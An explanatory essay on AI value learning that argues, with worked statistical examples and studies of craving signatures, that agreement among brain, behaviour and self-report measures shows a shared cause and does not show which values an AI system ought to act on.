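# Why agreement between brain, behaviour and self-report measures shows a shared cause rather than correct values

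## Estimating what people value from brain, behaviour and self-report

A value learner is an AI system that infers from data what people value and acts on the inference. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue aims people would want them to pursue. Such a system could record people's brain activity, observe their choices, or ask them what they value. Some researchers want to combine these sources, but concluding that the system has found a person's values because all three agree confuses a question about measurement with a question about ethics.

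Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the usual argument for having a machine learn human values instead of having its designers write them down. Human values are complicated and often contradict one another, so designers would get something wrong, and a capable system would magnify even a small mistake. Their example is a domestic robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but does not know that the family loves it. The hope is that a system that starts out uncertain and learns from watching people will do better.

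It is hard to tell whether an estimate of someone's values is correct. An engineer can test a program that recognises cats against photographs whose contents everybody agrees on, but there is no agreed set of correct values to test an estimate against. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), complained that no satisfactory definition of human values exists. Formal work also lacks a way to check. In 2011 the researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that holds a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that score each outcome by how good it is), weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted average score. Sotala pointed out in *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015) that this gives neither us nor the AI any criterion for judging whether a utility function is correct.

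Asking a person what they value produces another self-report, watching them for longer produces more behavioural data, and scanning them for longer produces more brain data. Researchers can therefore check each kind of evidence only against the other kinds, which is why agreement among them looks so valuable.

### The three channels

Self-report is the easiest to understand of the three kinds of evidence, or channels. Psychologists often use a questionnaire built on the work of Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten types, such as benevolence, power, security and hedonism. The types vary along two dimensions, one from concern for oneself to concern for others and the other from keeping things as they are to openness to change. The questions are about guiding principles because, as *A Hedonism Hub in the Human Brain* explains, the theory behind them treats values as ideals with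 an "ought" character, which a list of likes and dislikes would not capture.

Chuang, Su and Goh (2020), in *Neural responses reveal associations between personal values and value-based decisions*, estimated what participants valued by having them rate each item from −1 (the opposite of what I value) to 7 (extremely important), then subtracting each person's own average. The subtraction adjusts for people who rate everything highly. A 6 for security is a sign of a strong priority if the person's average is 3, but not if it is 6.

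For the behavioural channel, the analyst fits a preference model to choices. The model assigns every option a hidden worth, r, and assumes that people pick the better option more reliably as the gap in worth grows. In the Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers commonly use to train chatbots on human comparisons, the probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

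A gap of 1 means the person picks A about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the values of r that make the observed choices most probable. These values reflect anything that made the person pick A, whether conviction, an urge or a misread label.

Chuang and colleagues asked participants to accept or reject 225 bets, each with a stated chance P of winning M points and a chance 1 − P of losing the same number. The expected value of a bet is P × M − (1 − P) × M, so a 71% chance of winning 48 points is worth about 20 points on average. Someone who only wanted points would accept every bet with a positive expected value and reject the rest. The researchers fitted a model to all the decisions to test whether questionnaire scores helped predict them after accounting for the odds and the stakes. They found a modest link in 43 young adults. People who rated hedonism higher accepted somewhat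 more of the bets they were likely to lose, mainly when the stakes were small, but they did not gamble more overall. This pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039).

The neural channel works differently because a brain scan doesn't come in units of value. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons are active. To get an estimate, a researcher fits the signal in each small cube of brain tissue to another quantity, such as the size of a bet or a rating. Among Chuang and colleagues' participants, for instance, those who prized security showed a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, as the stakes rose. Alternatively, a program called a decoder learns to predict the rating or choice from the signal. Either way, researchers interpret the brain data using something outside the brain, often one of the other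 two channels. A decoder that has learned to reproduce people's ratings will agree with those ratings, so some of the convergence (agreement between estimates from different channels, usually a correlation across people or items) results from how the estimates were made.

To study Schwartz's values, Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues (2021), in *Neural coding of human values is underpinned by brain areas*, showed 23 people 50 value items in an fMRI scanner, including "honesty", "wealth" and "world peace". Participants thought about each item for three seconds, then had two seconds to rate its importance in their life by pressing one of five buttons, which kept finger movement out of the thinking period. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the midline behind the forehead, was more active for values concerned with other people's welfare than for values concerned with one's own success and pleasure.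 The study detected no difference along the other dimension, openness versus conservation.

Leszkowicz and colleagues also looked for regions whose activity during those three seconds varied with the rating, and found none. This is a problem for a value learner, because the scans could be used to distinguish two kinds of value but not to tell how much a person cared about either. With usable scans from only 22 people, a search across the whole brain could easily miss a small effect, so the result is weak evidence that no such signal exists, but it is still a reason not to assume that one does.

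It is also unclear which signal counts as "value". Brosch and colleagues had people rate the importance of behaviours such as "correcting injustice" and, on the same four-point scale, how much they liked activities such as eating an apple. According to *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, liking engaged the regions usually active in studies of economic choice, while importance engaged a partly different set. A system that infers values from the first set may mostly learn what people enjoy.

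### Proposals to ground AI in the brain

Sarma and Hay based their 2016 proposal on what they called two converging lines of evidence, one behavioural and one neuroscientific. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven had listed seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay suggested that human values consist of these systems, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. In their view, a value learner that started from this picture would need fewer examples and so do less damage while learning.

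They added that mammalian values are not the same as human values. Rage, for example, has identifiable circuits and recognisable behaviour, so the brain and behavioural evidence agree about it, but hardly anyone would want a machine to promote it.

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) worried that the science might not hold up, and in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* they called for a coordinated effort to replicate the key findings on human values before anyone designed AI around them. They pointed to an unresolved dispute over whether emotions are evolved programs or things people construct through social inference. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) restated the approach and announced a project to collect studies worth replicating. Replication is a reasonable request, but it would only establish what brain circuits do, not which of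 them a machine should serve.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) briefly touches on which human tendencies to build into AI. It proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural data, building the relevant ones into AI, and discarding tendencies such as aggression and power-seeking. Someone has to decide to keep care and discard aggression, because brain scans don't show which tendencies are worth keeping.

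More recent work uses brain signals directly as feedback for AI systems. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people as they watched or steered a software agent through simple tasks, such as landing a spacecraft. Participants wore a headband that measures blood flow by shining infrared light into the front of the brain, a technique called fNIRS. Decoders estimated from the signal how well the agent was doing. Their average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 67% for telling good performance from bad and 46% for three grades of performance.

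In a follow-up, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used such decoders to help train a simulated robot arm to pick up and place a block. The arm learned faster when the decoder's output adjusted its estimates of how good each action was. This benefit shrank as the researchers added noise to the decoder, so the signal was contributing to the improvement. But the decoder's "good" and "bad" training labels came from near-optimal robot policies, not from the participants, and the researchers acknowledge that these labels may not match what the participants thought. The decoder learned whether the robot was performing well by the engineers' standard, which is useful but falls short of learning what anyone values.

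*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring preference. Ten people wore caps that record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) while each judged 130 AI-generated images "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". In the full system, when the decoder detects "unsatisfied", a second model rewrites the request and the image generator makes a new image, without retraining either model. The best decoder matched participants' verdicts about 81% of the time. Participants judged each image twice, and the researchers dropped every trial on which the two verdicts differed. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it also removes the cases in which people were undecided, so the 81% describes agreement between brain and report only where the report was consistent.

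Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, would take the step into training large general-purpose models. In the standard method, a model learns to produce outputs that score well on a reward r fitted to human ratings, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Donoso's "reinforcement learning from human brain" adds a term:

reward = r + α × B − β × (drift from the starting model),

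where B is a signal from the brain's valuation regions and α sets how much it counts. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiment behind it yet. Part of its appeal for Donoso is that some valuation signals are automatic and need no intention, which lends them a degree of objectivity. Automatic is also a fair description of a craving. If a craving raises both the rating and the brain signal, this formula pays for it twice.

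### Measuring one thing and not another

The experiments follow a common practice in the wider field, which is to measure values without defining them. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and recorded what each assumed about values. They found that 90% treated values as measurable, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The figure for definitions is less reliable, because the reviewers agreed with each other about 75% of the time on that question, compared with 89% on measurability. The sample also grew out of four well-known papers, most of them about training on human feedback, which biases it towards preferences. The practice would still be common after a generous allowance for both problems.

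Psychologists have a standard test for this situation, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It is a table of correlations used to check whether a measure captures what it should. The researcher takes at least two traits, say depression and anxiety, and measures each by at least two methods, say a questionnaire and an interview. Campbell and Fiske required both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that the two measures of depression correlate strongly with each other. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not also track something it is meant to be distinct from, so the depression measures should correlate less with the anxiety measures, even where the format is the same. If the depression scores correlate as strongly with the anxiety scores as with each other, they may reflect only general distress.

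In value learning, the methods are brain, behaviour and self-report. The traits would have to include both the values a person holds and anything an observer might mistake for them. Zhang and colleagues measured one trait, satisfaction, by rating and by EEG, which fills in a convergent cell of the table but leaves the discriminant cells empty.

### From a shared cause to target values

The inference from agreement to values goes like this:

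1. Estimates of what a person values from the neural, behavioural and self-report channels agree.
2. The channels go wrong in different ways, so chance or a fault in one of them is an unlikely explanation.
3. Therefore a common factor, an unobserved variable that causes the scores on all three, explains the agreement.
4. Therefore the common factor is the person's target values, the values the system ought to act on.

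Steps 1 to 3 are causal claims that data can support or undermine, and the equations of common-factor models determine how far. Step 4 answers a normative question, of the same kind as the one *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* raises about which values, if any, we ought to encode in machines. Moving from step 3 to step 4 therefore requires a bridging premise, a normative claim that justifies going from "this state drives all the measures" to "this is what the system should act on".

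The need for one is clearest when we consider what the common factor could be. Step 3 could hold in each of the following cases, but step 4 follows easily only in the first.

An endorsed value is something a person, on reflection, accepts as a reason to act and wants to be guided by. For example, a retired teacher visits a lonely neighbour every Sunday. She looks forward to the visits and says they matter to her, and if someone offered to rid her of her concern for the neighbour, she would refuse.

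A craving is a strong urge that the person may or may not endorse. A smoker who has been trying to quit since January may still think of little but cigarettes during a long meeting, go outside to smoke at the first break, and tell anyone who asks how badly he wanted one.

A habit is a learned response that a situation keeps triggering even when the person no longer wants the outcome. For example, someone turns on the television every evening when they come home, though they stopped enjoying the programmes years ago. If asked whether television matters to them, they may think of what they do every night and say yes.

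Shared bias is an error that shifts several measures in the same direction. Suppose a shopper believes that a brand of bottled water is purer than tap water, when the company fills the bottles from the same mains. She buys it and says it tastes better, and her brain may well respond to it more strongly. If she learned where the water comes from, all three measures could change together.

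## What agreement among three measures does and does not show

An invented example shows how far statistics can help with the step from agreement to a common factor. Suppose a value learner studies several thousand smokers to find out how much each one values smoking. It measures how strongly their brains respond to pictures of cigarettes, how much they will pay for a cigarette, and how important they say smoking is in their lives. It then rescales each set of scores to an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Brain and behaviour correlate at 0.48, brain and self-report at 0.42, and behaviour and self-report at 0.56. With this many smokers, chance cannot explain correlations of that size.

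### Three correlations and three loadings

The standard model for such data goes back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence tests in 1904. It treats each score as a mixture of a common factor and error:

x_i = λ_i η + error_i

Here x_i is a smoker's score on channel i, η is the smoker's position on the common factor, and the loading λ_i is how strongly that channel responds to the factor. The factor has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The error covers everything else that affects the channel, and the model assumes that the errors are unrelated to η and to each other.

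To find the correlation between two channels, multiply their equations together and average over all the smokers. Every term that contains an error averages out to zero, which leaves

r_ij = λ_i λ_j.

So the brain loading times the behaviour loading must equal 0.48, and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the brain, then dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels the other two loadings:

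λ_brain² = (0.48 × 0.42) / 0.56 = 0.36.

The brain loading is therefore 0.6, which makes the behaviour loading 0.8 and the self-report loading 0.7.

The model now reproduces all three correlations exactly. But it had three adjustable loadings to fit three correlations, so it would have fitted almost any others just as well, and the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is true. Three channels can test the model only when their correlations are among the few it cannot fit. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, would require a loading of 1.13 and an error with negative variance, which is impossible. The psychologist David Kenny lists this problem, called a Heywood case, among the difficulties of fitting such models, and one remedy is to conclude that the model is wrong and change it.

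Four measures can test the single-factor model. Suppose the learner also counts how many cigarettes each person smokes in a day, with a loading of 0.5. This count should then correlate at 0.30 with the brain score, 0.40 with behaviour and 0.35 with self-report. The model now has to fit six correlations with only four loadings, so it could fail. If the correlation with self-report were 0.60 instead, no set of loadings would fit.

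Even a model that passes leaves a lot open. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) collects some awkward results about latent variables, which are unobserved variables like η. In one, people tossed coins and the researcher scored the tosses as if they were answers to test questions. The scores fitted a standard model of ability perfectly, although there is no such thing as an ability to toss heads. In another, a model with one continuous factor predicts the same correlations as a model with two types of person. The learner therefore can't tell from the smokers' correlations whether smokers differ by degree or come in two kinds.

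The correlations among the three measures are even less help in deciding what to call the latent variable, η. If one analyst labels it "endorsed value" and another labels it "craving", both will calculate the same loadings and predict the same correlations for any further measure, because the label is not in the equations. As Borsboom and colleagues put it, attaching theoretical content to a latent variable requires an inference that the data do not supply.

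### When the factor is mostly craving

The label makes a large practical difference. Suppose that, unknown to the analyst, the common factor has two ingredients:

η = 0.3V + 0.954C.

V is endorsed value and C is craving. They are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The coefficients are chosen so that their squares add up to 1 (0.09 + 0.91), which keeps the variance of the factor η at 1. Endorsed value therefore accounts for 9% of the variance in η, and craving for the other 91%.

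Adding the three channels gives each smoker one score, which contains 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.1 units of η. Each channel contributes 1 to the score's variance, and twice the sum of the three correlations adds 2.92, for a total of 5.92. The standard deviation is therefore 2.43, so the score correlates with η at 2.1 / 2.43 = 0.86. Its correlation with V is only 0.3 times as large, or 0.26.

Most psychologists would be satisfied with a correlation of 0.86 between a score and its underlying cause. If the variables are normally distributed, the total will put two randomly chosen smokers in the right order on η about 83% of the time and on endorsed value about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

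Adding more channels of the same sort doesn't raise the total's correlation with V much. With ten channels, each with a loading of 0.7, the total would correlate with η at 0.95 and with V at 0.29. With a hundred, the correlations would be 0.995 and 0.298. Extra channels bring the total closer to η by cancelling out error, but even a perfect measurement of η would correlate with V at only 0.3.

That ceiling applies to channels that pick up endorsed value only through η. The learner could exceed it by measuring V more directly, perhaps by asking smokers whether they would refuse a pill that took away their wish to smoke. Suppose the answers correlate with V at 0.8 and are unrelated to craving. They will then correlate at only 0.14 with the brain score, 0.19 with behaviour and 0.17 with the importance rating. The one-factor model still fits perfectly, and the pill question has a loading of 0.24,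 the lowest of the four. An analyst who removes weak items would drop it. A common weighting scheme, which divides each item's loading by its error variance, would keep it but give it about 5% of the total weight. A learner that relies on agreement will therefore largely ignore the study's best measure of endorsement.

A valid score can still have this problem. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. This standard is demanding in one respect, because it requires a cause where many psychologists had settled for a correlation. The three-channel total meets it for craving. Read literally, though, the definition also makes the total valid for endorsed value, because a change in V would shift everyone's score a little. A learner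 that is going to act on the score also needs information about how much of it comes from craving and how much from endorsed value.

### Correlation without a common factor

In the example so far, we have assumed that some common factor exists. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known argument for that assumption in his common cause principle, published in 1956, after his death. Suppose two events, A and B, happen together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Reichenbach held that either A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C "screens off" A from B: once we know whether C happened, also knowing whether A happened doesn't help us predict B.

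Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose two leading actors usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through it with numbers. The actors' food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The bad food explains the excess. But when both actors are ill on a particular night, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%, so the shared illness could still be a coincidence. The principle explains a pattern over many nights but doesn't guarantee the cause on any one night. In the same way, a single smoker could score high on all three measures by chance.

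The learner can also use screening off to find out what η is, if it can measure the candidates separately. The correlation between brain and behaviour would fall only from 0.48 to 0.46 among smokers with the same level of endorsed value, but to 0.08 among smokers with equally strong cravings. That would be good evidence that craving caused most of the correlation, but not proof, since according to the encyclopedia's supplement, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, something can satisfy Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

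People who say that agreement "shows a shared cause" tend to forget the other two possibilities, in which one measured thing causes the other. Here is a model of the smokers with no common factor in it:

behaviour = 0.48 × brain + error

self-report = 0.20 × brain + 0.47 × behaviour + error

The brain's response to cigarettes could plausibly make people buy them, and people asked how important smoking is could judge partly by how much they smoke. A model with these effects reproduces the correlations of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56 as well as the common-factor model does, apart from rounding.

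Training a brain decoder on people's ratings also builds in some agreement between its output and those ratings. Testing the decoder on new people shows whether what it learned about ratings generalizes, but doesn't make its output independent evidence of what those people value. A claim that the three measures share a cause therefore needs evidence about how each score was produced, as well as the correlations.

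The smokers' correlations describe differences between people, which is a further complication for a system that serves one person at a time. A model can fit a whole population without fitting most of the people in it. Borsboom and colleagues argued that a model of differences between people can support the claim that people with more of the latent variable η tend to score higher, but not the claim that η produced any particular person's answers. In their example, the statement that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent is warranted only as a comparison with somebody else, not as a description of how his mind worked.

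The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disagreed in 2015, arguing that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger's argument shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. Either way, a learner that wants to know what drives one smoker can't simply infer it from data on a few thousand others.

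Measuring the same smoker repeatedly, the obvious remedy, can also produce correlations without a common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are correlated because both have risen over the past few centuries, though neither affects the other and nobody supposes they have a common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober raised this as a counterexample to Reichenbach. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that successive years are not independent samples, so the correlation in the record doesn't show that the underlying probabilities are related. The same thing could easily happen with a smoker's data. If a headset's sensors slowly become more sensitive over a winter in which the smoker happens to buy more cigarettes, the brain and behavioural scores will rise together for unrelated reasons.

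### What agreement can rule out

Scientists often rely on agreement between methods, and with good reason. Philosophers call this triangulation, or robustness analysis. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gave an argument for it from engineering. If a system has m independent ways of working, each of which fails with probability p, all of them fail together with probability p^m. So if three measures each mislead 20% of the time and their faults are independent, all three will mislead at once in only 0.8% of cases.

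The philosopher Robert Hudson argues against triangulation. If one method is reliable, he says, we don't need the others, and if none is, adding more unreliable ones doesn't help. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, reply that reliability comes in degrees, and that several imperfect methods together can support a conclusion better than any of them alone. They are right, and the smokers are an example, since no single channel correlates with η above 0.8 but the total correlates at 0.86.

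Agreement among measures guards against error only if their faults are independent. Wimsatt calls it "illusory robustness" when researchers wrongly assume this independence, and warns that even the best investigators can miss the mistake for a long time. If a craving makes all three measures wrong in 10% of cases, adding two more measures that respond to the same craving will not reduce that 10%.

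Measurements from a brain scanner, a shop till and a questionnaire are not necessarily independent just because the devices are so different. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that relying on different materials, assumptions or theories is not enough to make an argument from robustness sound. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2023), in *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science*, similarly hold that variety of evidence is what counts, not variety of data or methods. But the formal results in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* led to the conclusion that "more varied evidence confirms more strongly" is at best a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

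Whether two methods are independent also depends on what researchers use them to find out. In their 2016 paper, Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen, with MEG, which picks up the tiny currents that neurons produce. Because the physics is so different, the two provide fairly independent evidence about which part of the brain is active. They are much less independent as evidence about what the person is thinking, because both rely on the same assumptions about which region does what. Similarly, brain, behaviour and self-report measures may be fairly independent as evidence that a smoker strongly wants a cigarette. But they share a weakness as evidence that the smoker endorses wanting it, because a strong unwanted desire can affect all three.

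Kuorikoski and Marchionni discuss attempts to combine brain data, choices and self-reports in research on the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, and economists disagree about whether they do so out of a real concern for fairness or because of something about the artificial setting. Some neuroscientists have pointed out that acting on this concern activates much the same circuits as other rewards, which suggests that it is genuine. But many of the brain studies repeat the standard games with the players in a scanner. If something other than unfairness upsets the players, it could cause both the rejections and the brain activity, and their agreement would not show a concern for fairness.

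Kuorikoski and Marchionni's solution is to intervene. Researchers have given players benzodiazepines, drugs that dampen emotional reactions, to see whether behaviour changes as the fairness explanation predicts. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think it also helps to ask players why they rejected an offer, since people who were only anxious about the laboratory probably wouldn't report anger at an unfair offer, though they could.

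The same approach would work with the smokers. A nicotine patch can weaken a craving within hours, and few people change their minds about what matters in life that quickly. If all three scores fell soon after the smokers put on patches, craving had probably been raising the scores.

### How agreement changes the odds

The learner can use probability theory to calculate how much agreement should change its mind. For example, it might start with three explanations for one smoker's high score on any of the channels: the smoker endorses smoking (probability 0.5), a craving or shared bias raised the score (0.2), or the score is noise specific to that channel (0.3). All three channels will agree with probability 0.8 under either of the first two explanations, and with probability 0.1 if the score is just noise.

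When the channels agree, the learner uses Bayes' rule to multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of agreement under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

| Explanation | Before | Probability of agreement | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed value | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Craving or shared bias | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
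| Channel-specific noise | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Agreement is evidence for endorsed value, since it raised the probability of endorsed value from 0.5 to 0.68. But it raised the probability of craving or shared bias by the same proportion, from 0.2 to 0.27. Both rose because noise became less probable. The odds of endorsed value against craving or shared bias are still 2.5 to 1. Those odds come entirely from the learner's starting assumptions, which agreement did not test.

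Agreement is also weaker evidence against noise if the measures are not independent. Suppose the researchers trained the brain decoder on ratings, and people partly based their ratings on their own behaviour. A high score on one measure by chance would then tend to raise the others. If that raises the probability of agreement under noise from 0.1 to 0.5, the probability of an endorsed value given agreement is only 0.56.

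To do better, the learner needs a combination of measures that would probably disagree if the rival explanation were true. This fits the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness, which Kuorikoski and Marchionni regard as compatible with their own. For Schupbach, a new kind of evidence is useful when it rules out a competing explanation of the earlier results. When scientists first saw pollen grains jiggling in water, one possible explanation was something peculiar to that type of pollen. Seeing other types jiggle too ruled this out, but not a vital force present in all pollen.

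The learner could replace its behavioural measure with a decision that people make in advance. For example, it could ask smokers in the morning whether they want a packet delivered that evening. Someone who endorses smoking will probably say yes, but someone who only craves it in the evening may well say no, while still showing a strong brain response to cigarettes and rating them as important. Suppose asking in advance lowers the probability of agreement under craving from 0.8 to 0.2. It would not change the answer of a smoker who mistakenly believes that cigarettes are good for the lungs, because that person will order them at any time of day. Craving and shared bias therefore need separate probabilities. If the original 0.2 is split into 0.15 for craving and 0.05 for shared bias, and the measures still agree, the probabilities become 0.80 for endorsed value, 0.06 for craving, 0.08 for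 shared bias and 0.06 for noise.

This time, agreement does raise the odds of endorsed value over craving, from about 3 to 1 to more than 13 to 1. The odds against shared bias stay at 10 to 1, because the new test gives a person with a false belief no reason to answer differently.

### Measuring craving and endorsement separately

The multitrait-multimethod matrix turns this idea into a systematic test. The learner measures craving and endorsement as two separate traits, each by asking and by observing. It asks smokers how strong their urge is and observes what they pay for a cigarette on the spot. It asks whether they would refuse the pill that removes the wish to smoke, and observes whether they turn down a free course on quitting. Suppose that each measure has a loading of 0.8 on its own trait and 0.3 on its method, because some people give high answers to every question and others are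 free with their choices. If craving and endorsement are unrelated, the correlations will look like this:

| | Craving, asked | Craving, observed | Endorsement, asked | Endorsement, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, asked | 1 | | | |
| Craving, observed | 0.64 | 1 | | |
| Endorsement, asked | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1 | |
| Endorsement, observed | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 1 |

Measures of the same trait correlate at 0.64, and measures of different traits hardly correlate at all, even when they use the same method. This pattern meets Campbell and Fiske's criteria. It also explains why the pill question, on its own, looked like a weak measure of the common factor. If endorsement were not separate from that factor, the pill question and the quitting course would correlate at about 0.24 × 0.24, or 0.06. They correlate at 0.64, so the analyst needs a second factor.

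Wimsatt reports Campbell and Fiske's complaint that very few of the properties proposed in the social sciences show much convergent and discriminant validity. One reason is that the result depends on whom the researchers study. Suppose they give similar tests to coffee drinkers, most of whom are happy to want coffee, and that craving and endorsement correlate at 0.9 in this group. The two questionnaires will then correlate at 0.67, which is higher than the 0.64 between two measures of the same trait. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the measures fail to distinguish craving from endorsement. Yet the difference matters a great deal for the few people in the group who may be trying to give up coffee.

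The matrix can also separate only the traits that researchers thought to include. The smoker with the false belief about lungs has a strong urge, refuses the pill and turns down the course, so both endorsement measures come out high. To catch the error, the researchers would first have to suspect the false belief and then add a measure of what people believe about smoking.

The learner could not work out what to do from even a perfect matrix. If the words "craving" and "endorsement" were swapped in it, every number would stay the same, because each trait passes the tests exactly as well as the other. Wimsatt treats robustness as a criterion of what is real, just as we trust that a table is there because we can both see and feel it. By that criterion, the craving is as real as the endorsement. Endorsement may well deserve priority because it is what people themselves want to be guided by,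 but that is a claim about which motives have authority over a person's life, and a correlation can't support it or count against it. A tobacco company and a clinic for people who want to quit smoking could agree on every figure in the same study and use it for opposite purposes.

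## Alcohol craving, where all three measures agree

In people with alcohol dependence, brain scans, questionnaires and drinking records agree much as the invented smokers' scores do. Those whose brains respond more strongly to pictures of alcohol report more craving and drink more. But these people had enrolled in a treatment trial, so the common factor is probably an urge that many of them wanted help with.

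### A brain pattern fitted to ratings

*A neuromarker for drug and food craving distinguishes drug users from non-users* (Koban, Wager and Kober, 2021) introduced the brain measure, called the Neurobiological Craving Signature. The 2023 journal version uses scans of 99 people from three studies. Some used cocaine, alcohol or cigarettes, and the rest were non-users of similar age, sex and race.

In the scanner, each person saw 50 pictures of drugs and 50 of appetising food, for six seconds each. Before each picture, they received an instruction to think about either the immediate benefits of consuming the drug or food ("now") or the harm of consuming it repeatedly ("later"). A few seconds after the picture, they answered "How much do you want this?" on a scale from 1 to 5.

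The researchers averaged each person's scans for each rating, which gave them up to five brain images per person. An algorithm then looked for a set of weights, one for each small cube of brain tissue, that would turn an image into a good estimate of the rating. To score a new scan, multiply the activity in each cube, a_v, by the weight for that cube, w_v, and add up the results:

signature score = Σ w_v × a_v

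A scan has far more cubes than the study had images, so an unrestricted search would have fitted the noise. The algorithm therefore grouped cubes whose activity rose and fell together, and shrank the weights of groups that contributed little. To check the result, the researchers divided the participants into ten groups and predicted each group's ratings using weights fitted on the other nine.

This check guards against a pattern that works only for the people whose scans were used to build it. But some of the signature's agreement with what people say they want comes from training it on ratings, as with any decoder trained that way.

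The published signature also separated drug users from non-users with 82% accuracy. This is more impressive than agreement with ratings, because the training data did not label who used drugs. But the data included ratings from non-users, who hardly wanted the drugs at all, so any pattern that predicted ratings well would have separated the two groups to some extent.

The "later" instruction lowered both the ratings and the signature's response. Thinking about the harm of cigarettes for six seconds is unlikely to change what anyone values, so both measures must partly reflect what the person is thinking about at that moment.

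### A test on 39 drinkers

Nobody used drinking records to fit the signature, so the fitting can't explain any agreement between the signature and later drinking. *The neurobiological cravings signature (NCS) as a predictive neuromarker of clinical outcomes* (Löfberg, Harp and colleagues, 2026) looked for such agreement in people with alcohol dependence. Kober helped create the signature and co-wrote this study, so the test was not fully independent.

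The participants came from an earlier trial at Linköping University in Sweden, which enrolled 56 people to test whether magnetic pulses aimed at the insula, a brain region involved in craving, would help them drink less. They received real or sham stimulation on 15 weekdays over three weeks, and handled an alcoholic drink before each session to bring on craving. The stimulation changed neither craving nor drinking, so Löfberg and colleagues could analyse both groups together. Of the 43 people who finished treatment, 39 had comparable scans. These 39 people, seven of them women, had been drinking an average of about 416 grams of alcohol a week, or roughly five standard Swedish drinks a day.

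The scan took place at the end of the three weeks. Participants matched pictures of drinks, choosing which of two went with a third, rather than rating how much they wanted a drink. Löfberg and colleagues calculated a signature score from the difference between each person's responses to alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks.

These scores accounted for about 29% of the variation in craving on the day of the scan, as measured by a standard questionnaire (adjusted R² = 0.29). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.73). The signature therefore still predicted craving in a new country, with a new scanner and a different task.

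The score also predicted drinking. A score one unit higher went with about 10 percentage points more heavy drinking days (days with at least five drinks) and 0.32 micromoles per litre more phosphatidylethanol, a substance that forms in the blood when people drink. A phosphatidylethanol level above 0.3 indicates heavy drinking. One unit is a big difference in score, about one and a half standard deviations in this group. The blood test is valuable because participants reported their own heavy drinking days, and people can forget or play down how much they drank.

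The relapse results are purely predictive because they cover only the 12 weeks after the scan, whereas both drinking measures cover all 15 weeks of the trial, including the three before the scan. Of the 20 people with high scores, 19 went back to heavy drinking, compared with 11 of the 19 with low scores. The hazard ratio for low scores was 0.35, so among people who had not yet relapsed, those with low scores relapsed at about a third of the rate of those with high scores. The confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.80, so the real difference could be much smaller.

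At the best cut-off Löfberg and colleagues found, the score correctly classified 20 of the 30 people who relapsed and seven of the nine who didn't, or 69% of all 39. Predicting that everyone would relapse would have been right 77% of the time. The score is therefore more useful for ranking people by risk than for predicting whether any one of them will relapse.

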